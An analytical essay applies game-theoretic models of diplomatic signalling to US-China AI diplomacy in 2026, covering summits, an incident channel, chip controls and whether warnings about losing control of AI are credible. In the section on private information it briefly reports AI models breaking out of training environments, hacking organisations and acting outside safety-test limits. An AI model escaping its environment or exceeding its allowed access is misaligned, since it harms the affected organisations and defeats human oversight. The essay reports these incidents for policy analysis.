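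The United States was also trying to influence Egypt. The State Department's *Arab-Israeli Crisis and War, 1973*, a collection of documents, cites Kissinger's later explanation that one message to Cairo was meant to make Egypt withdraw its invitation to Soviet troops. Trager partly accounts for this, since he also attributes the Soviet retreat to Egypt's fear of a superpower conflict on its soil.

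The Soviet threat may not have been a calculated move either. In *Stumbling Toward Armageddon*, Radchenko (2018) uses newly declassified documents to argue that the episode was bad crisis management. If so, the model describes the two governments as more deliberate than they were.

### When an offer to trade looks like weakness

James Morrow argued in 1992 that offering to link two issues may make a state look weak, and that the fear of looking weak can keep states from offering compromises. Trager replies that this is one possible equilibrium of his own model. If the target thinks that only weak states offer to split the issues, no state will make such an offer, and the target will never see evidence that its belief is wrong.

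That reply explains how the belief can persist, but the two models also differ in what is secret. In Trager's model, everyone knows what war is worth to each side, and only the stakes are secret. A listener who hears "Power isn't worth a war to us" therefore learns only about power. In Morrow's model, the sender's value for war is also secret. A state might then admit that it won't fight over power because it expects to do badly in any war, and its rival would conclude that it won't fight over water either. Trager's result is therefore safer to apply to governments that know each other's military strength well and are unsure only of each other's priorities.

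A similar problem arises if the stakes are correlated. Trager assumes they are independent but acknowledges that they often won't be. He notes that when two issues are very similar, a willingness to concede one may signal a willingness to concede the other.

In the worked example, if the downstream state's stakes tend to be high together or low together, more states would fight over both issues or over neither, and both of those types send the message "both matter". Once the correlation between the stakes passes 1/6, that message is true less than two-thirds of the time. An upstream state with one high stake then does better to refuse, and the equilibrium breaks down. A less precise one replaces it, in which a state that would fight over neither issue sometimes says that both matter and sometimes that only one does. That equilibrium lasts until the correlation reaches about 0.83.

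The model also allows only two levels for each stake, so a state never wants to demand a concession on either issue and let its rival choose which. Trager expects such offers to appear in a model with more levels. The omission matters because these offers are common in real negotiations.

### When a credible threat makes war more likely

In the cases discussed so far, a message has lowered the risk of war when the target believed it. Michael Joseph's 2021 article *A Little Bit of Cheap Talk Is a Dangerous Thing* argues that states can communicate their intentions persuasively, and that doing so can raise the risk of war.

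Trager's two-issue model leaves little room for this, because the target can only yield or refuse. In *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy*, Trager lets a threatened state adjust its policies or strike first, so a credible threat can endanger the state that makes it. Suppose the upstream state would fight rather than concede two issues, and becomes certain that its neighbour will fight to get them. It then expects war, and if striking first gives any advantage, it has no reason to wait.

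Some evidence suggests that hostile words do harm. Clayton Thyne's study of civil wars, cited in *Can Cheap Talk Deter?* (Tingley and Walter 2011), found that negotiations were more likely to fail when one side sent hostile costless signals. But hostile words may be more common in negotiations that were going to fail anyway.

### Evidence from diplomatic archives

*How the scope of a demand conveys resolve* (Trager, 2013) later extended the idea to a single dispute in which a compromise is possible. A state can demand either a full concession or a compromise. Demanding a full concession might win everything, but it makes the compromise less likely. A state that would settle for the compromise may be unwilling to risk losing it, so the size of the demand conveys resolve. Even a state that would never go to war has a reason not to exaggerate, because it could come away with less.

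This qualifies the rule that talk about one issue conveys nothing. The rule holds when every type of sender ranks the possible messages in the same order, but the rankings can differ once a sender could lose a compromise by demanding more. The chapter "The Scope of Demands" in his book *Diplomacy* (2017) gives two conditions for this. The compromise must be worth something to states that would prefer it to war, and there must be some chance that the target will reject a large demand even when it believes the demand is serious.

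The book gives an example from 1859, shortly before Italian unification. The kingdom of Piedmont-Sardinia was conducting military operations near the Austrian border. Mediators suggested a compromise in which Austria would pull back and Piedmont would demobilize. Austria privately refused and insisted that Piedmont demobilize first. Everyone already knew what Austria wanted, but not whether it would fight rather than compromise. After the refusal, the British ambassador to Austria wrote that he had no hope that Vienna would accept. Austria had conveyed its resolve, but Austria and Piedmont were at war that spring.

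Trager thinks private messages can inform in four ways: through the scope of a demand, a threat that risks a breach in relations, a promise to a protégé that may drag its protector into war, and an approach to another state that exposes the speaker's difficulties. To test his ideas on more than selected cases, he coded the Confidential Print, the British Foreign Office's internal collection of diplomatic papers, from 1855 to July 1914.

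Maddux, Hall and colleagues (2020) review the book in *Roundtable XI-16* and praise the data. Todd Hall finds that the evidence appears to support the argument clearly, but he and another reviewer, Anne Sartori, identify limits in the archive. Sartori notes that diplomats may not write exactly what they think, because they want to impress their superiors and promote their own policies. Hall adds that the papers contain only the signals officials noticed and the reasons they chose to give, so they would not record a message that an ambassador ignored out of prejudice.

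Hall also doubts how far the findings generalize. The diplomats of that period were experienced and shared a clear set of aims and rules. Outsiders to that culture, as the Bolsheviks were at first, might not interpret a limited demand in the same way. The equilibria in Trager's model depend on such a shared understanding, because the states could also treat every message as meaningless.

According to Hall, the book's central insight is that private diplomacy can create serious risks, such as war or worse relations. Sending a message does not itself harm the sender, but in Trager's models the message becomes credible because a false claim can lead to a worse outcome.

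### Threats in the laboratory

Tingley and Walter tested costless threats in a setting where theory predicts they will fail. Their subjects were students playing for money. A defender faced eight challengers in turn. Each challenger chose whether to enter, and the defender then chose whether to fight. One defender in three was "strong" and preferred to fight, and the rest preferred to give in. Challengers did not know which kind they faced but could see how the defender had treated earlier challengers.

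All subjects first played without communication. In the second part of the experiment, each defender could privately tell the current challenger whether it would fight. Later challengers never saw the message, so a defender who bluffed did not damage its reputation for honesty. Since every defender gains from threatening, challengers should ignore the threat. They did not:

| Challenger's situation | Entered without a threat | Entered after a threat |
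|---|---|---|
| First to face the defender | 83% | 38% |
| Second, after the defender had faced a challenge without backing down | 26% | 12% |
| Second, when nobody had yet challenged the defender | 100% | 52% |
| Any later turn, after the defender had backed down | 95% | 85% |

Threats also changed how defenders behaved. Ninety percent of them fought more often in the first period when they could issue threats. Among defenders who had backed down in an earlier period, 17% fought when talk was possible, compared with less than 3% when it was not.

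Tingley and Walter suspect that some players did not fully understand the game. A skilled defender would always threaten, so a threat may have shown challengers that the defender knew how to play. They also consider the possibility that some people dislike lying, or like to act consistently with what they have said. Participants always played the version with threats second, so practice may explain part of the difference.

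The game has only one issue, so Trager's mechanism cannot explain these results. Threats deterred challengers even where he and most other theorists would expect them to fail, but only for a short time. Threats from defenders who had never backed down stopped deterring challengers after the second period. By the later periods, challengers could judge a defender by its past actions, and they were slightly more likely to enter after such a threat. Tingley and Walter conclude that costless threats matter most between parties who know almost nothing about each other, which is rarely true of long-standing rivals.

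## What the United States and China say about AI, and where they compete

The United States and China have held official talks about AI since 2024 while competing to lead in it. Six issues recur in their statements and policies: loss of control, misuse by small groups or individuals, AI in nuclear and other military decisions, chips and export controls, open-weight models (AI models that anyone can download and run), and market leadership. Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in May, September and November 2026, and their governments agreed to hold regular talks on AI and open a channel for reporting incidents. In the same months, each government restricted the flow of chips between the two countries, and neither promised to slow its AI development.

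### Talks up to 2024

In November 2023, both governments signed the Bletchley Declaration at Britain's AI Safety Summit. The signatories warned that the most capable AI models could do catastrophic harm if people misuse them or fail to control them. Later that month, Xi and President Joe Biden agreed to start talks on AI between their governments.

Those talks took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. According to China-US Focus (2024), they ended without decisions or a joint statement, though both governments said they were satisfied to have exchanged views. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* reports that the agenda was military uses of AI, but the discussion drifted to politics and trade because Washington sent technical experts while Beijing sent political and foreign policy officials.

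Later in 2024, the two governments agreed to hold a second round, as Geopolitechs reported in *China and the US agreed to hold the 2nd intergovernmental dialogue*. There is no public sign that they held it before Biden left office.

Biden and Xi did reach one specific understanding. When they met in Peru in November 2024, they affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. An AI system could still help detect an attack or plan a response, as long as a human decided whether to fire. Some later accounts, such as one on the blog AI Prompt Packs (2026), overstate this as an agreement to keep AI out of nuclear command and control.

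### The Beijing summit, May 2026

At Davos in January 2026, Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences called for reviving the official dialogue, and in Munich in February, the former Chinese vice foreign minister Fu Ying urged joint work on catastrophic AI risks, according to the newsletter AI Safety in China. Just before Trump's visit to Beijing in May, the official newspaper *People's Daily* described AI safety, alongside climate change, as a challenge that China and the United States share.

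The two governments then gave different accounts of the summit. The White House's list of results, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), included new boards for trade and investment, sales of aircraft and farm products, and Chinese promises about rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets and electronics. It did not mention AI or chips.

On 19 May, the Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun told reporters that the two leaders had held constructive discussions on AI and agreed to launch a dialogue between their governments. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* summarizes his remarks.

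The accounts also differed on matters other than AI. Liu (2026), in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, compared the two readouts and concluded that Washington was promoting deals, while Beijing was promoting a doctrine.

The US and Chinese governments signed nothing on AI at the Trump-Xi talks, and the US trade representative said that chip export controls had not come up (Stan, 2026, *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*).

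### The Washington summit, September 2026

A few days before Trump received Xi at the White House, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese vice premier He Lifeng met in New York to discuss trade and AI. Bessent called the talks "very successful", as CNA reported in *US Treasury chief says meeting with China on trade, AI 'very successful'* (2026). The Chinese side called them candid, in-depth and constructive, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Bessent said the United States had proposed a mechanism for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security.

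Trump was arguing against regulation at the same time. Earlier in September he had called fears about AI a hoax, and on 22 September he told the UN General Assembly that the United States would reject any global mechanism to control the technology.

The next day, the heads of the American AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI asked the UN Security Council for shared rules. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic suggested that countries start with agreements all could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. They would then build ways to verify each other's commitments, and finally a global alert system.

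Hours before meeting Xi on 24 September, Trump posted that "super intelligence", his name for AI, would be a big topic, "but I want to leave it exactly where it is". He said this was China's position too, and wrote, "Our guardrail is the DOJ [Department of Justice]!"

At the White House, Xi said that the United States and China had the capability and responsibility to keep the development of AI "always under human control". The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) contrasts this with Trump's argument for unrestricted development to maintain America's lead.

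China's foreign ministry gave the fullest official account of the private talks, and *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026) quotes it at length. In that account, Xi said the two countries might compete in AI but could cooperate even more, and should "draw on each other's strengths, not guard against each other". He proposed that they continue their dialogue, jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI, and keep it under human control.

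The ministry also reported Trump as saying that AI concerned the future of humanity and that the two countries should strengthen cooperation on it. The White House had not published a readout by the next morning, so at that point only the Chinese government had put the remark on record. The remark is much warmer than Trump's post of the same day.

### The two lists of results

Both governments published lists of results as the visit ended. The American list is the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and The Next Web's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026) quotes from its passage on AI. The Chinese list is Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). The two passages on AI compare as follows:

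| Point | White House | China |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the dialogue | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incidents | A bilateral communication channel for "SI incidents" | A bilateral communication channel for "AI incidents" |
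| Name of the technology | Both leaders agreed to call it "super intelligence" | No such agreement; "AI" throughout |

The wording is so close that officials probably negotiated it. The Chinese list does not include the phrase about human control that Xi had used two days earlier. The White House did not say what counts as an incident.

China's list also includes a military item that does not mention AI. The two armed forces agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible".

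The two governments then described the dialogue differently. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote that the United States was committed to dialogue but that the dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". China called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026).

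### Was it the first dialogue?

On 24 September, China's commerce ministry said that the two countries had held their first dialogue on AI, after the meeting between Bessent and He. Roytburg repeats the claim. It is literally wrong, because the two governments had met in Geneva in 2024. Xu and Yang (2024), writing in the state-run *China Daily*, called the Geneva meeting "the first intergovernmental dialogue", and SecurityWeek's *China and US Envoys Will Hold First Top-Level Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence* described it similarly beforehand.

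The ministry may have meant that the September meeting was the first under the trade consultation channel. The news aggregator V³ News describes it that way in *China and the United States hold first AI dialogue*, and this fits the facts. Tsinghua CISS, a security studies centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, describes the 2026 dialogue as a restart.

White House and State Department officials led the American side in Geneva. The new channel is between Bessent and He, who also negotiate over tariffs and trade, so they discuss AI safety in the same meetings as the economic disputes.

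### Shenzhen, November 2026

On 10 November, Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York that he expected the two sides to use the dialogue to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology". He also expected them to have a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents. ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports the speech, as well as Trump's statement in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

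Bessent also warned that "our interests will not always coincide". His plans included no commitment to slow AI development, as ChinaTechNews notes in *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026).

A week later, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

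Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. China published its account the same day in Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). The account contains one sentence on AI, in which Xi called on the two countries to coordinate "to guard against safety risks" and to ensure that AI always remains under human control. It attributes no remark on AI to Trump and does not mention chips or military AI.

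At the summit, Trump said that the United States opposed global regulation of AI, as EconoTimes reported in *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

The next day, Bessent told the television channel CNBC about a further agreement. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes him describing it in three ways:

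- Humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes".
- AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions".
- Nobody should launch a "major military operation" without a human being involved.

The first version is much broader than the others. It would cover a single drone choosing a target, whereas the last might require only that a human approve the operation as a whole. Any of the three would go well beyond the 2024 understanding on nuclear weapons. But the evidence for the agreement comes from Bessent's account, because the Chinese readout contains only Xi's general sentence about human control. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that, more than a week after the summit, neither side had explained how the agreement would work.

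Bessent had expected the Shenzhen meeting to advance the new dialogue. Neither government appears to have announced a separate round of the dialogue in November. Trump and Xi were due to meet a fourth time in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

### Shared, mixed and contested issues

The two governments want the same outcome on some of the six issues and opposite outcomes on others. In the table below, an issue is shared if neither government gains when the other fails, contested if one government's gain is largely the other's loss, and mixed if both descriptions fit.

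| Issue | Classification | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Shared aim, disputed remedy | Officials on both sides want humans in command, but Trump opposes new limits |
| Misuse by small groups | Mostly shared | Either country could be the victim |
| Nuclear and other military decisions | Mixed | Both risk an accidental war, and both want the military benefits of AI |
| Open-weight models | Mixed | They spread useful and harmful abilities alike, and China gains influence by sharing them |
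| Chips and export controls | Contested | Washington restricts what Chinese companies can buy |
| Market lead | Contested | Only one country can be ahead |

On loss of control, Xi's statement about human control and Bessent's about human judgment are similar in meaning, but the two sides disagree over what to do. Trump presented the Justice Department as a sufficient guardrail. Beijing did not welcome a slowdown either, and Stan reports that it dismissed the AI industry's own proposal for one as fearmongering.

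According to the Chinese readout of the September talks, Xi proposed joint prevention of AI misuse. The American alert proposal covers incidents that threaten national security. A commentary from Tsinghua CISS uses the example of biology, where it says AI could give small groups or even individuals abilities that only advanced state laboratories once had, to neither country's benefit. It also warns that a government could mistake a cyber incident involving AI for deliberate escalation by its rival.

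The two countries can also disagree over misuse. Bessent said in November that attackers were using "dangerous" Chinese models in cyberattacks, and that the best defence was for American laboratories to keep their lead.

The two countries' interests in military AI are mixed because neither wants to give it up. Another commentary from Tsinghua CISS calls a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic. It recommends that the two countries also consider the possible benefits and look for red lines both can accept.

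### Chips

Chips are the most active dispute. AI companies train and run their models on specialized processors, and the American firm Nvidia designs many of the best. In November 2025, after Trump and Xi met in South Korea, the White House announced a trade deal in which China committed to end its retaliation against American chipmakers and to "effectively eliminate" its export controls on rare earths (*President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations*, 2025). Six months later, the White House's list from the Beijing summit again included a Chinese promise to address shortages of rare earths, so the first commitment evidently had not settled the matter.

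Washington also cleared roughly ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, to buy up to 75,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips each, or about 750,000 in all. Stan reports that by July a US trade official said "very few" had shipped, and that in September Chinese customs officers were still blocking the chips. Bessent said in November that China had placed few orders because it was trying to build its own chips, an effort he thought was "probably many years behind".

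Bessent said that Nvidia's second-tier H200 remained the most advanced chip China could buy under licence. Beijing has turned away most H200s, and the United States has not agreed to loosen its controls on more advanced designs such as the B30A, according to Domino Theory's *How chip export controls might factor into the U.S.-China AI safety dialogue*.

On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened the controls again, with new restrictions that cover chips in overseas data centres where Chinese companies can rent computing power. The summit did not resolve the dispute, as Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Analysts interviewed for CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) listed the new curbs among the things that could test the détente.

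Experts disagree about whether to link chip controls to AI safety. Domino Theory cites Sebastian Mallaby of the Council on Foreign Relations, who thinks Washington should consider loosening the controls in exchange for an AI safety pact. It also cites the consultant Paul Triolo, who argues that publicly attributing Chinese progress to theft and loopholes will make technical safety talks harder.

### Open models and the market lead

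China presents open AI as something it shares with the world. In July 2026 it launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy. Roytburg writes that Beijing pitched it to developing countries as a way to share AI instead of letting a few American companies dominate. Pakistan, a founding member, told the UN Security Council in September that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology". Roytburg interprets this as a criticism of American chip controls or of rules that would favour a few closed models.

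Open models also make it harder to judge which side is safer. OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, over the summer. Its chief executive, Clement Delangue, told the Security Council that the safeguards on closed American models had stopped his team from using them for defence, so it had used an open Chinese model instead. Brookings lists the approach to open-source models among the questions the two governments need to settle for their dialogue to work, along with China's access to American models and the link to chip controls.

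Both governments treat AI as a source of national wealth. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations (2025) reports that American and Chinese participants at an unofficial meeting in October 2025 agreed that both countries saw the digital economy and AI as core sources of future competitiveness. They cited "America's AI Action Plan" and China's "AI Plus" initiative. Asia Times (2026) reports that Chinese commentators also saw the September summit as part of the AI race, claiming that Washington wanted to discuss AI because it feared Beijing was gaining the upper hand.

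### What each government did after the other spoke

Some statements preceded a change in the other government's conduct, and others did not:

| Speaker and date | Statement | What the other government did |
|---|---|---|
| China, May 2026 | The leaders agreed to launch an AI dialogue | The United States held talks on AI in September, and the White House confirmed the dialogue |
| United States, September 2026 | Proposal to notify each other of AI incidents | China agreed to a channel within days, but the two sides had published no procedures by mid-November |
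| United States, September 2026 | The leaders agreed to say "super intelligence" | China went on using "AI" in its September list and its November readout |
| China, September 2026 | The two countries should not "guard against each other" | The United States tightened its chip controls in November |
| China, September 2026 | AI must stay under human control | Bessent used similar language in November and reported an agreement on military AI; Trump still opposed global rules |

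A change that follows a statement may have other causes. The United States proposed incident alerts in the same week that Amodei asked the Security Council for an alert system, so Washington may have been responding to its own companies as much as to Beijing. The November chip controls may also have had domestic causes. They came days after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned over a relationship that had led to spying allegations. Asked about the controls, Bessent praised Trump's "very firm line".

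Neither government appears to have announced any change in how it develops or tests AI in response to the other's statements about human control.

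## Can a state speak credibly about losing control of AI while it competes?

Suppose that Washington or Beijing privately concludes that it may lose control of its most advanced AI systems, and tells its rival so. The case for believing the warning rests on shared interest and has four premises:

1. Both countries lose if people lose control of AI.
2. Each government privately knows something relevant, such as how seriously it takes the danger or what it has seen in its own systems.
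3. The listener can act on this issue separately, for example by sharing incident reports or safety methods.
4. The message changes little in what the listener believes or does about the race for military and economic advantage.

If all four premises are true, safety is a direction of agreement. A government that exaggerated or hid the danger would lead its rival to respond badly to a threat they share, and would gain nothing in the race. The rival could then believe a warning even though the government gave up nothing to send it. People who follow or take part in US-China talks on AI disagree about each premise.

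### Would both countries lose?

Analysts in ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) say that an extinction event would devastate both China and the United States, though they differ on how likely one is. American experts make the same point to Chinese colleagues at unofficial meetings, according to a participant's account in Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* (Mythos is an Anthropic model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws.) The Americans argue that even if the first serious incident happened in the United States, its consequences would soon reach China, so neither side concedes anything by cooperating.

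Some Chinese institutions seem to agree. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a Washington think tank, reports that the Shanghai AI Lab has developed its own tests for extreme risks. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said the results were similar to his company's. Carnegie concludes that recognition of these risks is "no longer one-sided". *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a collection by the American research institute MIRI, includes a Chinese warning that AI could replace humans and cause their extinction in the long term.

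The premise fails if a government thinks that only its rival will lose control. Some Chinese experts told Geopolitechs' writer that China already regulates AI through several agencies, while the United States lacks even a basic federal framework. Bloomberg's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026) reports that in August 2026 Yuyuantantian, a social media account affiliated with the Chinese state broadcaster, wrote that America's frontier models had "already developed in a distorted direction". A government that takes this view wants to hear about American accidents. If it also expects the damage to stay in America, it has less reason to help prevent the accidents.

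It also fails if a government would rather risk losing control than lose the race. Trump told reporters in Ireland in September, "Whoever wins with AI wins." *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) explains the attitude by timing, since defeat by a rival is an immediate danger and misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues aims its makers did not intend, is a future one. In its model, a government's payoff is its own capability minus some multiple of its rival's. The payoff does not include the danger of losing control, so a government that pauses alone always does worse.

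*Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) includes the danger of disaster in its model. A state gets 1 if it wins the race and uses the technology safely, 1 − η if its rival does, and 0 if there is a disaster, where η is called enmity. A state would therefore accept any risk of disaster below η to win the race itself rather than let its rival win safely. In the main simulations η is 0.9, so the state would accept a risk of almost 90%.

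Other modellers expect self-interest to favour restraint. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) treats the harm from an uncontrolled superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, separately from the harm of domination by a rival. If the harm from losing control is much larger, it can outweigh the benefit of winning a risky race. Governments in this model choose between a complete pause and a race with a 15% risk of catastrophe.

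Even if both governments fear a disaster, a warning may not change what either does. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race in which everybody bears the damage from a catastrophe and the winner takes nearly all of the prize. A player that expects its rival to race will bear the damage whether or not it waits, so greater damage gives it little reason to wait. Players race even when they expect to lose on balance, in what the paper calls the "suicide region", and greater damage makes that region wider. A government in such a race could convince its rival completely of the danger and still see the rival race on. It would have no reason to lie, but speaking wouldn't help it either. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) likewise find in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* that when the market is large enough, companies race even though they expect success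 to leave them worse off.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) gives more reason for hope, because a competitor in its model can make everyone safer by holding back. Two companies choose how fast to advance. The danger depends on how far the more advanced one has gone beyond a safety threshold, which rises at a fixed speed. When the danger is low, racing is the only equilibrium. When it is high, racing without limit is no longer an equilibrium, and the companies can keep to the pace of safety research ("pacing"). In between, both racing and pacing are equilibria, and both companies prefer pacing. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China.

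A promise to pace tells the listener nothing even in that middle range, where talk looks most useful because each company would pace if it expected the other to. Each company's profits fall as its rival advances, so a company that secretly intends to race also wants its rival to pace. It would say "we will slow down if you do" just as a sincere company would, so the promise is not self-signalling by Farrell and Rabin's test.

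### What does each government know?

A government can get private information from its own AI systems, but much of what those systems did in 2026 became public. The German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* (2026) lists the summer's incidents. In July, a group of OpenAI models broke out of their training environment and hacked OpenAI and Hugging Face. Anthropic then found that its models had compromised three other organisations. Google's Gemini and Kimi-K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, also acted outside the limits of their safety tests. Because these incidents are public, neither government tells the other much by saying that AI systems sometimes escape.

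The remaining private information concerns what happens inside unreleased systems, and companies know more about that than governments do. A government can report only what it has found out, so a sincere official has little to share without an agency that can evaluate models and define thresholds. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that the dialogue needs such agencies. The German Marshall Fund describes a nominally "voluntary" American review of models before release, which gives Washington some information about upcoming models.

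How much a government would sacrifice to keep control is also private information, and it can change. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) studies the related problem of how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. It points out that signalling models usually assume a state's character is fixed, whereas officials are replaced and individual officials' aims change. It calls this the type shift problem. Geopolitechs reports that Chinese observers have a worry of this kind, that Congress or a later administration could undo an agreement and then use China's concessions as evidence that China was not complying.

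China and the United States also mean different things by AI safety. Chinese officials and companies think mainly of current issues such as chip restrictions, content rules and copyright in training data, according to Geopolitechs, while the Americans think of catastrophic risks and future loss of control. Both governments can therefore truthfully say "We take AI safety seriously" without either learning whether the other fears losing control. Officials would leave much less room for misunderstanding if they described what an AI system did and what people could not make it stop doing.

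### Can the listener act on safety alone?

American experts have proposed several responses that would let the race continue mostly unchanged. Geopolitechs lists testing, standards and principles for reducing risk, none of which requires a country to hand over its core models. The experts often suggest starting with red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses, and limits on what AI agents may do without permission. Some would go further and build an emergency shutdown switch into the most advanced systems.

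The Carnegie Endowment favors narrow talks on extreme risks because it considers a grand bargain neither realistic nor desirable. A September column in Jewish World Review argues that the talks "must be insulated from the rest of the US-China economic contest". Sharing safety methods could also make restraint easier. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, faster progress on safety widens the range of conditions in which companies can pace and narrows the range in which they can race.

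But the most direct precaution is to go slower, and that necessarily affects a state's position in the race. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* treats safety as "a tax on capability", because checks and staged releases slow progress. Geopolitechs argues that if Washington reviews models like Mythos before release, American companies will release them later and Chinese companies will catch up. Washington then has a strong reason to want China to adopt similar reviews, whatever Washington believes about the danger.

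When the listener has a single action for both issues, as in the earlier example, the two sides' ideal actions differ by half the sum of what the listener loses and the speaker gains from each unit of that action. In a race, China loses about as much from a month's delay as the United States gains, so the gap is about equal to the value of the delay. Once that value reaches a quarter of the scale, a warning intended to slow the other side conveys no information, even if both governments fear a disaster equally.

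The premise is therefore stronger for incident reports and safety methods than for pre-release review, and weakest for a pause. It also requires an official who can act on a report. But two days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, EconoTimes could find no public account of what would follow an alert on the new incident channel. The Asia Society warns that without agencies able to follow up, the leaders' endorsement "produces a channel rather than a process". If every report gets the same acknowledgement, the reports have no influence on what the listener does.

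A leader can also offer a rival benefits for holding back. *The IAEA Solution*, named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, models a pact in which the laggard agrees not to pursue one technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Such a pact can sometimes be self-enforcing. The laggard then relies much less on the leader's statements than on what the leader shares.

### Safety talk as a way to slow the other side

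Many Chinese commentators suspect that American warnings are a ploy. Yuyuantantian wrote that the "control" proposed by the United States was "an attempt to make China accept an order partly defined by American companies". Geopolitechs reports a more general suspicion that Washington seeks guardrails when its technological lead is small and uses pressure and restrictions when the lead is large. According to China-US Focus, people in China widely believe that the security narrative conceals a strategy of containment, even though both countries worry about losing control.

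In *MAD problem*, Tong Zhao, an expert on nuclear arms control at the Carnegie Endowment, says that Chinese strategists are generally sceptical of agreements with a technologically superior country. The article links this scepticism to the "unequal treaties" of the 19th century, which have left officials wary of deals that might slow China's development or lock it into second place.

In the same article, American diplomats complain in turn that China manipulates dialogue for political gain. They cite 2022, when China ended climate talks because Nancy Pelosi had visited Taiwan. The Geneva talks of 2024 did little to build trust. By Geopolitechs' account, the Americans raised China's possible misuse of AI, and the Chinese criticized American restrictions on their AI industry. Many Americans also doubt that China would stop if they did, though *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* disputes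 the common argument that "if we don't build it, then they will".

The theory supports some of this suspicion. A government that feared losing control of AI would warn its rival, but so would one that only wanted its rival to slow down. The rival can't tell from the warning alone which kind of government sent it.

The Chinese version fits the Trump administration badly, however. A president who wanted to frighten China into slowing down would be unlikely to call fears about AI a hoax and reject calls to slow development, as Trump did in September. The strongest American warnings come from companies and researchers. Xi has repeatedly called for human control of AI, but an American sceptic could question his motives in the same way. In May, published estimates put Chinese models six to twelve months behind the best American ones, and a country that is behind gains when the leading country takes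 more care.

Yuyuantantian's post also said that before talks can be "substantive", Washington must prove that its own companies are subject to the same safety, disclosure and audit rules. This amounts to a demand for a costly signal, since Washington would be reluctant to burden its own companies first if it only wanted China to slow down.

Some American companies have since accepted such a burden. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a precautionary slowdown, and Sam Altman of OpenAI scaled back development, according to ABC News. This is better evidence of fear than words, if outsiders can confirm that the companies slowed down. Amodei weakened the signal for a Chinese audience by warning that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead, "creating significant national security risk".

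### What "we fear losing control" gives away

The premise that the message changes little about the race is the hardest to defend. Some former American officials even recommend the talks because they affect the race. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reports their view that safety talks give Washington valuable insight into Beijing's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. Geopolitechs describes a corresponding Chinese fear that joint testing could become a way to collect intelligence on Chinese companies.

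One can test for spillover by asking what else a listener would conclude from the statement "we fear losing control", and whether the speaker would welcome those conclusions.

| What the listener may conclude | What it may then do | Speaker's temptation |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced AI is more dangerous than it thought | Slow its own development | Exaggerate the fear |
| The speaker's systems are very advanced | Hurry, or spy harder | Hide the fear |
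| The speaker's systems are easy to subvert | Look for ways to exploit them | Hide the fear |
| The speaker is about to slow down | Relax, or try to overtake | Depends on which it expects |

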